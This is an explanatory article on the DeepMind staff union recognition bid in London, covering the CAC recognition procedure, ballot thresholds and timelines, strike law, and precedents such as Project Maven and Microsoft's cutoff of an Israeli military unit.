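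Hewett did not address the Israeli contract. WIRED relied in both July and November on a company spokesperson's April statement about supporting national security for Google's view of its military work. That statement concerned the Pentagon agreement, so Google has apparently said nothing new about Israel during the union dispute.

### Has anyone agreed to hold a ballot?

Some of the coverage made a ballot sound more certain than it was. Bot Mutiny wrote that staff had asked "the government to intervene", and Steinhorn wrote in December that they "are voting on a union soon". A reader of both could easily conclude that the government had agreed to organise a vote.

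The CAC is a public body, but it makes its decisions independently of ministers. In November it had only received an application and still had to decide whether to accept it. Any ballot would come later, after the two sides had agreed on the bargaining unit or the committee had decided it for them. The organisers may have added to the confusion with their email, in which they were already asking colleagues to vote.

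The Central Arbitration Committee does not appear to have published anything about the DeepMind application. Its page on Unite, the CWU and Google UK Limited concerns the 2025 case, not the DeepMind application.

The Central Arbitration Committee can order an employer to recognise a union without a ballot when most of the workers concerned already belong to it. It did this in May 2026, when it ordered the news organisation Politico to recognise the National Union of Journalists. The CWU and Unite have not published membership figures for DeepMind, but they are putting so much effort into turnout that they are probably not sure they have a majority.

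### Does the application cover 1,000 people or 1,200?

In May, Fortune reported that the unions wanted to represent around 1,000 staff tied to DeepMind's London office, and the CWU said "over 1,000 workers". WIRED's report on the application gave roughly 1,000 in "product-focused roles". Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that the union would negotiate for 1,200 employees, and gave the same number for the whole office.

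The figures probably differ because about 1,200 people work for DeepMind in London and the unions have applied to represent about 1,000 of them. WIRED saw the application, so its figure for the bargaining unit is probably more accurate. The laboratory may also have grown since May, or Steinhorn's sources may have counted differently. The committee could still change the bargaining unit if Google argues that the unions have defined it wrongly.

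Who is left out could matter more than the exact total. No published report explains what counts as a product-focused role. An engineer who improves Gemini presumably has one, but a scientist doing basic research might not. These 1,000 people can already join a union, though Bot Mutiny wrongly wrote that they "would qualify for union membership" if the application succeeded.

The size of the group also affects how many votes the unions would need. Steinhorn's interviewees hoped that more than half of the 1,200 would vote and that most of those would vote yes. That could mean as few as 301 yes votes, about a quarter of the office, or 251 in a group of 1,000. About 300 DeepMind staff had reportedly sought to join the CWU by April 2025, so the organisers' target looks realistic if most of them joined and still work there.

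A win on those numbers would be valid under the current rules. The 40% threshold that applied until April 2026 would have required 480 votes in favour out of 1,200. But Google could point out that three quarters of the office had not voted for a union, which might weaken the organisers' position if they later made demands about Israel.

### How long could a decision take?

Two recent cases give a rough idea of how long the Central Arbitration Committee might take to reach a decision. The journalists' union applied over Politico on 17 November 2025 and won recognition just under six months later. The CWU's case over the Apple shop in Cambridge took more than a year before the committee refused recognition. If the DeepMind case takes as long as the Politico case, a decision would come in early May 2027, a year after Chadfield's letter, or near the end of November 2027 if it takes as long as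 the Apple case. Both dates fall before the first term of the Nimbus contract ends in May 2028.

Staff are still working under the same arrangements as before the letter. The research strikes that organisers discussed in May have not begun, as far as published reports show. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

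## Could a recognised union stop Google's sales to the Israeli military?

A recognised union could not order Google to stop selling to the Israeli military, and British law would not oblige Google even to discuss the subject. The unions would have to make the sales do Google more harm than good, through strikes, resignations or bad publicity. A strike called openly over Israel would probably be unlawful. A strike over recognition, pay or a contractual right to refuse work would have a better chance in court. Even if Google gave in to the pressure, it would still be bound by the Nimbus contract, which reportedly bars it from cutting off service to Israel.

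### How the CAC decides on recognition

The CWU and Unite have applied under Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, which sets out how a union can win recognition from an unwilling employer. A panel of three Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) members handles each case, according to the government's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*. One has experience representing employers and another representing workers.

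The panel first decides whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit must already belong to the unions, and two unions applying together must show that they will cooperate. The employer has five working days to respond and to hand over a list of everyone in the unit. If Google disputed the unions' membership figures, a CAC official would compare its list with the unions' own without telling the company who had joined.

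A recognition agreement with any other independent union blocks an application if it covers even one worker in the unit. Prospect's agreement with Google doesn't block the DeepMind application because it covers only access. But Google could in theory have stopped the application by recognising Prospect first.

The panel normally has ten working days to make this first decision. For an application received on 12 November, that period ended on 26 November, though the panel can extend it. If the panel accepts the application, the unions cannot apply again for substantially the same group for three years, even if they withdraw. If they lose a ballot, the three years run from the defeat. A loss in 2027 would prevent them from applying again until 2030, well after the first Nimbus term ends in May 2028.

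Once the CAC accepts the application, the unions have five working days to ask for access to the staff. Both sides must avoid "unfair practices", such as threatening to discipline people to influence the result. The CAC can order a new ballot if an employer breaks this rule, and can impose recognition if the employer then ignores its orders. The restrictions on internal forums that DeepMind staff complained about in July came too early to count as an unfair practice, but similar conduct after acceptance might.

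The two sides then have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they fail, the panel has ten more to decide it, and must give priority to whether the unit is compatible with effective management. Google could use this stage to argue for a larger group in which a smaller share of workers support the unions. If the unit changes, the unions have to pass the 10% test again.

The panel then tests support for the union. If most of the unit are union members, it normally grants recognition without a ballot. But it must hold a ballot if it thinks one would be good for industrial relations, or if there is credible evidence that many members don't want the union to bargain for them. The second exception could matter at DeepMind if people joined to protest against military contracts and have no interest in collective pay talks.

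An independent organisation runs any ballot, and the employer and unions split the cost. Staff who join the unit after the application date cannot vote. After the result, the CAC declares whether the employer must recognise the unions.

The standard periods for accepting the application, settling the bargaining unit and holding a ballot add up to 70 working days. Voting would then end in late February 2027 only if nobody asked for extra time or complained about the other side's conduct.

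### The thresholds for a group of 1,200 people

The November application falls under the easier rules that took effect on 6 April 2026, which the official notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* explains.

| Test | Rule | In a unit of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 10% of the unit belong to the unions | 120 members |
| Recognition without a ballot | More than half belong to the unions | 601 members |
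| Ballot under the current rules | More than half of the votes cast | 351 yes votes if 700 people vote |
| Ballot before April 2026 | The same, plus 40% of the whole unit in favour | 480 yes votes |

Suppose 700 of the 1,200 vote, with 360 in favour and 340 against. The unions would win under the current rules but would have fallen 120 votes short under the old ones. There is no minimum turnout, so if only 200 people voted, 101 of them could decide the result for all 1,200.

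The government can lower the membership threshold for acceptance to as little as 2%, which would be 24 people in this example. Until it makes new regulations, the threshold remains 10%, or 120 people, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The organisers probably don't need a lower threshold, because they would meet the current one if even half of the roughly 300 DeepMind staff who reportedly sought to join the CWU by April 2025 are members today.

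The result of a ballot is harder to predict. At the Apple shop in Cambridge, the CWU got as far as a vote under the old rules. The Central Arbitration Committee recorded that all 88 eligible workers voted and rejected recognition by 71 to 17. The union had complained of unfair practices by Apple, but the panel found none. A shop is a very different workplace from a research laboratory, so this result is a poor forecast for DeepMind, but it does suggest that reaching a ballot is little guide to who will win it.

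### Google would have to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays

If the unions won recognition, Google would have to negotiate with them over pay, hours and holidays. Schedule A1, as quoted in *British Airline Pilots' Association v Jet2.com Ltd* (The National Archives), limits compulsory bargaining to these subjects unless the parties agree to add others. That case was about whether an airline had to bargain over its pilots' rosters. Rosters at least concern when people work, while a customer's use of software is much further from the listed subjects.

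Employees who spoke to Steinhorn say DeepMind has used this limit in its own defence. Its argument is right about what the law can force Google to discuss, but the law does not stop Google from discussing other matters. Google could agree to bargain over ethics reviews, a right to refuse work or its military customers, with or without a CAC ruling.

Recognition would also require Google only to negotiate, not to agree. If the two sides can't settle how to conduct their talks, the CAC can impose a procedure that a court will enforce. Google would then have to attend meetings and answer the unions' claims, for example, but it could still reject every claim. An imposed procedure would also require Google to consult the unions about training, but that duty wouldn't cover military contracts either.

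Recognised unions have a legal right to information they need from the employer to bargain on the subjects for which they are recognised, and the CAC hears complaints about employers who withhold it. The unions could probably ask how DeepMind sets salaries, but they would struggle to show that they needed details of the Israeli Ministry of Defense's cloud purchases to bargain over subjects such as holidays.

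Pay talks would still give the unions something to trade. Members could, for instance, offer to accept a smaller pay rise if Google put a right to refuse military work into their contracts. DeepMind staff are well paid, so more of them might support this than in most workplaces. Google could turn the offer down.

### Could staff lawfully strike over Israel?

Organisers don't need recognition to hold the research strike they have discussed, because British unions can call strikes at companies that refuse to recognise them. But strikers usually break their employment contracts, and an employer can sue a union for encouraging them to do so.

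According to a Court of Appeal judgment, unions are immune from such claims only if there is a trade dispute and they have balloted their members and given the employer notice. If any of these conditions is not met, the employer can ask a court to stop the strike.

A researcher who comes to the office every day but refuses to improve Gemini is probably still breaking their contract, and Google could refuse to pay for a partial day's work.

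Section 244 of the 1992 Act defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain matters. These include terms and conditions of employment, dismissals, the allocation of work, discipline and union recognition, but not the employer's choice of customers.

The dispute can be about events outside the United Kingdom, such as the war in Gaza, but only if its outcome is likely to affect the strikers themselves in one of the listed matters. This condition is a serious difficulty for the demand to end Israeli use of Google's AI, because a DeepMind researcher in London would probably have the same pay, hours and duties if Google left Project Nimbus.

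UK law allows strikes over union recognition, so Google's refusal to recognise the unions may be their safest ground for a strike. A genuine pay dispute would also qualify. Members could vote for either strike because they were angry about Gaza, but the dispute itself would have to be mainly about recognition or pay. The more organisers presented it as a strike against the Israeli contract, the weaker their legal position would be.

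The Post Office Engineering Union, a forerunner of the CWU, faced this problem in 1983. Its members refused to connect Mercury, a new private telephone company, to the national network, and the union said they feared redundancies. The Court of Appeal examined letters and documents written for the union and concluded that it probably could not show that the dispute was caused by this fear rather than political objections to government policy, according to XpertHR's *Industrial action*.

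A judge could read the CWU's statement of 5 May 2026 in the same way. If the CWU later called a strike at DeepMind and said it was about something else, Google's lawyers would very likely quote the statement's demand about Israel and the US military in court.

A strike would also require a ballot in which only union members vote, whereas everyone in the bargaining unit votes on recognition. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, says that since 18 February 2026 unions have had to give employers 10 days' notice of a strike, and a successful ballot has authorised action for 12 months.

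At least half of the members balloted have also had to vote. The government plans to abolish this rule, but legal guides published after the Act passed differed on when. Chambers' *Employment Rights Act 2025 industrial action guide for employers* gave August 2026 as the expected date, while Mills & Reeve's *Employment Rights Bill overview of trade unions and industrial action measures* described the date as unconfirmed. If the rule still applies, a union balloting 300 members at DeepMind would need at least 150 of them to vote.

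### The BBC case and the right to refuse work

The closest British precedent is from 1977, when the BBC planned to transmit the FA Cup Final via a satellite over the Indian Ocean, which would let people in South Africa watch it. Members of a broadcasting union that opposed apartheid threatened to block the transmission, and the BBC went to court.

In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal ruled for the BBC. It found no trade dispute because the union objected to who would be watching and had not asked for any change in its members' terms of employment. A strike to stop Israel using Gemini looks very similar, since the employees would be objecting to who uses their work and not to their own conditions.

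But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested how the union might have brought its protest within the law. It could have asked the BBC for a contract clause excusing members from taking part in broadcasts that people in South Africa could watch. If the BBC had refused to grant or negotiate the clause, he said, "that might be a trade dispute". He added that terms and conditions can include things both sides accept in practice but have not written into a contract.

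The DeepMind staff's demand for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds closely resembles the clause Denning described. The demand concerns what an employee has to do at work, and Google could grant it while keeping all its customers. So there is a reasonable argument that a strike for this right would be lawful, even though a strike to end sales to Israel would not.

A later case strengthens the argument. Members of the teachers' union NASUWT refused to teach a disruptive pupil who had been excluded from a London school and returned after an appeal. The Court of Appeal held that this was a dispute about terms and conditions, because the teachers' contracts required them to follow a head teacher's reasonable instructions and the two sides disagreed about whether the instruction to teach him was reasonable (*P v NASUWT*, a summary by the trade union law firm Thompsons). Five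 judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously agreed that it was a trade dispute (Tes, *Unions applaud landmark rule*).

If teachers can lawfully strike over whom they must teach, AI researchers may be able to strike over what they must build. The comparison is imperfect because the teachers were objecting to something that affected their own working day, whereas a DeepMind researcher who objects to improving Gemini's video analysis may be troubled only by what somebody else does with the result.

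Later judges also don't have to follow Denning's suggestion, because it was a comment on a situation that was not before the court. Lord Cross warned against taking it too far in *Universe Tankships Inc of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation*, a House of Lords case a few years later. He said a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment by "insisting that the employer inserts appropriate terms" into contracts. The law was also more generous to unions in 1977, when a dispute only had to be connected with one of the listed matters. In 1982 Parliament changed the law to require that a dispute relate "wholly or mainly" to one of them.

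Much would probably depend on how the unions drafted the clause. An engineer's right to turn down a specific task, such as adapting a model for a military customer, looks like an ordinary term of employment. But a right to refuse any improvement to Gemini because the Israeli military might benefit would let staff stop work on the whole product, and a court could easily see that as a demand about Google's customers rather than about employment terms.

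The narrower clause is easier to defend in court but would do less to limit the Israeli military's use of Google AI, since few people at DeepMind are likely to receive a task specifically for that military. No British court has decided whether AI researchers can strike for a right like this, so even a carefully written demand would carry legal risk for the unions.

### How much pressure could researchers in London apply?

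The sales to Israel are worth little to Google compared with Gemini. Google's original forecast for the Ministry of Defense works out at about $75 million a year. Alphabet's revenue exceeded $400 billion in 2025, so the ministry would account for less than 0.02% of it. Google could easily lose more than the ministry's business is worth if a delay to Gemini drove away even a few large customers.

But if Google left, it would also risk the legal action and penalties that the Nimbus contract reportedly provides for, and other governments might wonder whether its staff could force it to abandon them too. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic has also shown AI companies that restricting military customers can hurt their business. These risks would probably matter more to Google's executives than the lost revenue.

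DeepMind's managers could not end the contract themselves, because it belongs to Google Cloud. Israeli customers could keep using the existing models during a research strike, because Google runs them in its data centres without day-to-day help from most researchers. The strike would slow future improvements, so it might not do Google much harm for months, while strikers would start losing pay immediately.

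The unit is also small. Its 1,200 people would be about 17% of Google's British staff and less than 1% of Alphabet's workforce. DeepMind had roughly 4,000 employees in 2024, judging by the share who signed that year's letter, so the London unit is probably less than a third of the laboratory. Google could move some urgent work to California, where British strike ballots have no effect and staff may not want to join a strike.

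However, some of these 1,200 people are extremely hard to replace, as Steinhorn's interviewees pointed out. They said the field moves so quickly that a model may be out of date by the time a new recruit has learned to work on it. Organisers have an interest in sounding powerful, but the reported lack of layoffs at DeepMind fits their account.

Current and former employees were less confident. They told Nolan that cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the technology industry had weakened workers' bargaining power since 2018. That is probably true of Google's staff in general, but much less so of the people who know how to train a leading model. The unions' strength would therefore depend on who in the bargaining unit was willing to strike, because a strike by fifty senior Gemini researchers could put more pressure on Google than one by several hundred people in jobs that are easier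 to fill.

Resigning may be a stronger threat than striking. Researchers can resign without a ballot or a trade dispute, and they may take their expertise to a competitor for good. But they lose their vote and their influence over colleagues. The resignations of Sofia Liguori and others have embarrassed Google, but there is no sign that these departures have changed its contract with Israel.

Google might agree more readily to smaller concessions. It could decline optional consulting work for the Ministry of Defense, or publish more about its military customers where its contracts allow this. It could also block some uses of Gemini for every customer, such as picking out soldiers in aerial footage. Israel might object to losing a feature under Nimbus, but Google could at least say that it was not singling Israel out. A general limit would also affect the Pentagon, which makes Google less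 likely to agree.

### Why Google gave up Project Maven

Staff who hope to change Google's mind often point to Project Maven. Google joined the drone footage programme in 2017, and most employees learned about it from colleagues and the press in early 2018. Thousands signed the protest letter, and about a dozen people reportedly resigned. That June, Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

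Employees succeeded without a union or a legal right to a say in the decision, because the project was damaging Google's reputation and its relations with the engineers it needed. This is the best evidence that DeepMind staff could influence a military contract without legal power over it. It also suggests that union recognition would be neither necessary nor sufficient to stop one.

Leaving Maven was much easier than leaving Nimbus would be. The Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google at first, although executives hoped it would lead to far larger ones. Google also only had to let it expire. Israel can extend Nimbus, so Google may not be able to leave just by waiting until 2028.

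Staff also had clearer evidence in 2018, when Google confirmed that the Pentagon was using its technology to analyse drone footage, though it said the work was not for offensive purposes. In the Israeli case, staff are arguing about uses that Google either denies or says it knows little about.

Since 2018, Google has also dropped its rules against AI weapons and dismissed dozens of people over the Nimbus sit-ins. If staff gain leverage by making controversial projects more troublesome for the company, as a researcher told Nolan, Google now seems willing to tolerate more trouble than it was then.

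The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors after Google left. If Google left Nimbus, Amazon could probably take over much of the work, since it already supplies Israel under the same scheme. Staff might still want Google to leave so that their own work no longer contributed, but the Israeli military might still have access to AI.

### Why Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a Unit 8200 surveillance project was storing Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then ordered a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

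Microsoft employees had been protesting for more than a year, and in August some occupied Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed several protesters. Their campaign probably made the story harder to ignore, but the decision came only after journalists had identified a specific unit and use, and a likely breach of Microsoft's rules against mass surveillance of civilians. Smith publicly thanked The Guardian for its reporting.

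Microsoft's case is a more useful precedent than Maven in one respect, because the customer was the Israeli military and Microsoft acted while its services were in use. Microsoft investigated without reading the military's files by checking its own business records, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands. Google has similar records, since it told The Washington Post roughly how much the CloudEx account spent on AI each month. It could therefore check more than its statements about limited visibility suggest, even if it couldn't see exactly what Israel was doing.

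Google may find it legally harder than Microsoft did to withdraw its services. Microsoft could rely on its ordinary terms of service, whereas Google reportedly agreed that the Nimbus contract would override its terms. If Google found the same kind of surveillance on its cloud, it might have to choose between tolerating it and facing a lawsuit from Israel. Microsoft's decision was also limited. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had quickly moved the data elsewhere and planned to store it with Amazon.

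Microsoft's case suggests that DeepMind staff would gain most from hard evidence of what Israel does with Google's AI. A union could give legal support to an employee who had such evidence and wanted to report it. But the Google Cloud staff who handle the Israeli accounts are the most likely to see it, and they would not be in the DeepMind bargaining unit.
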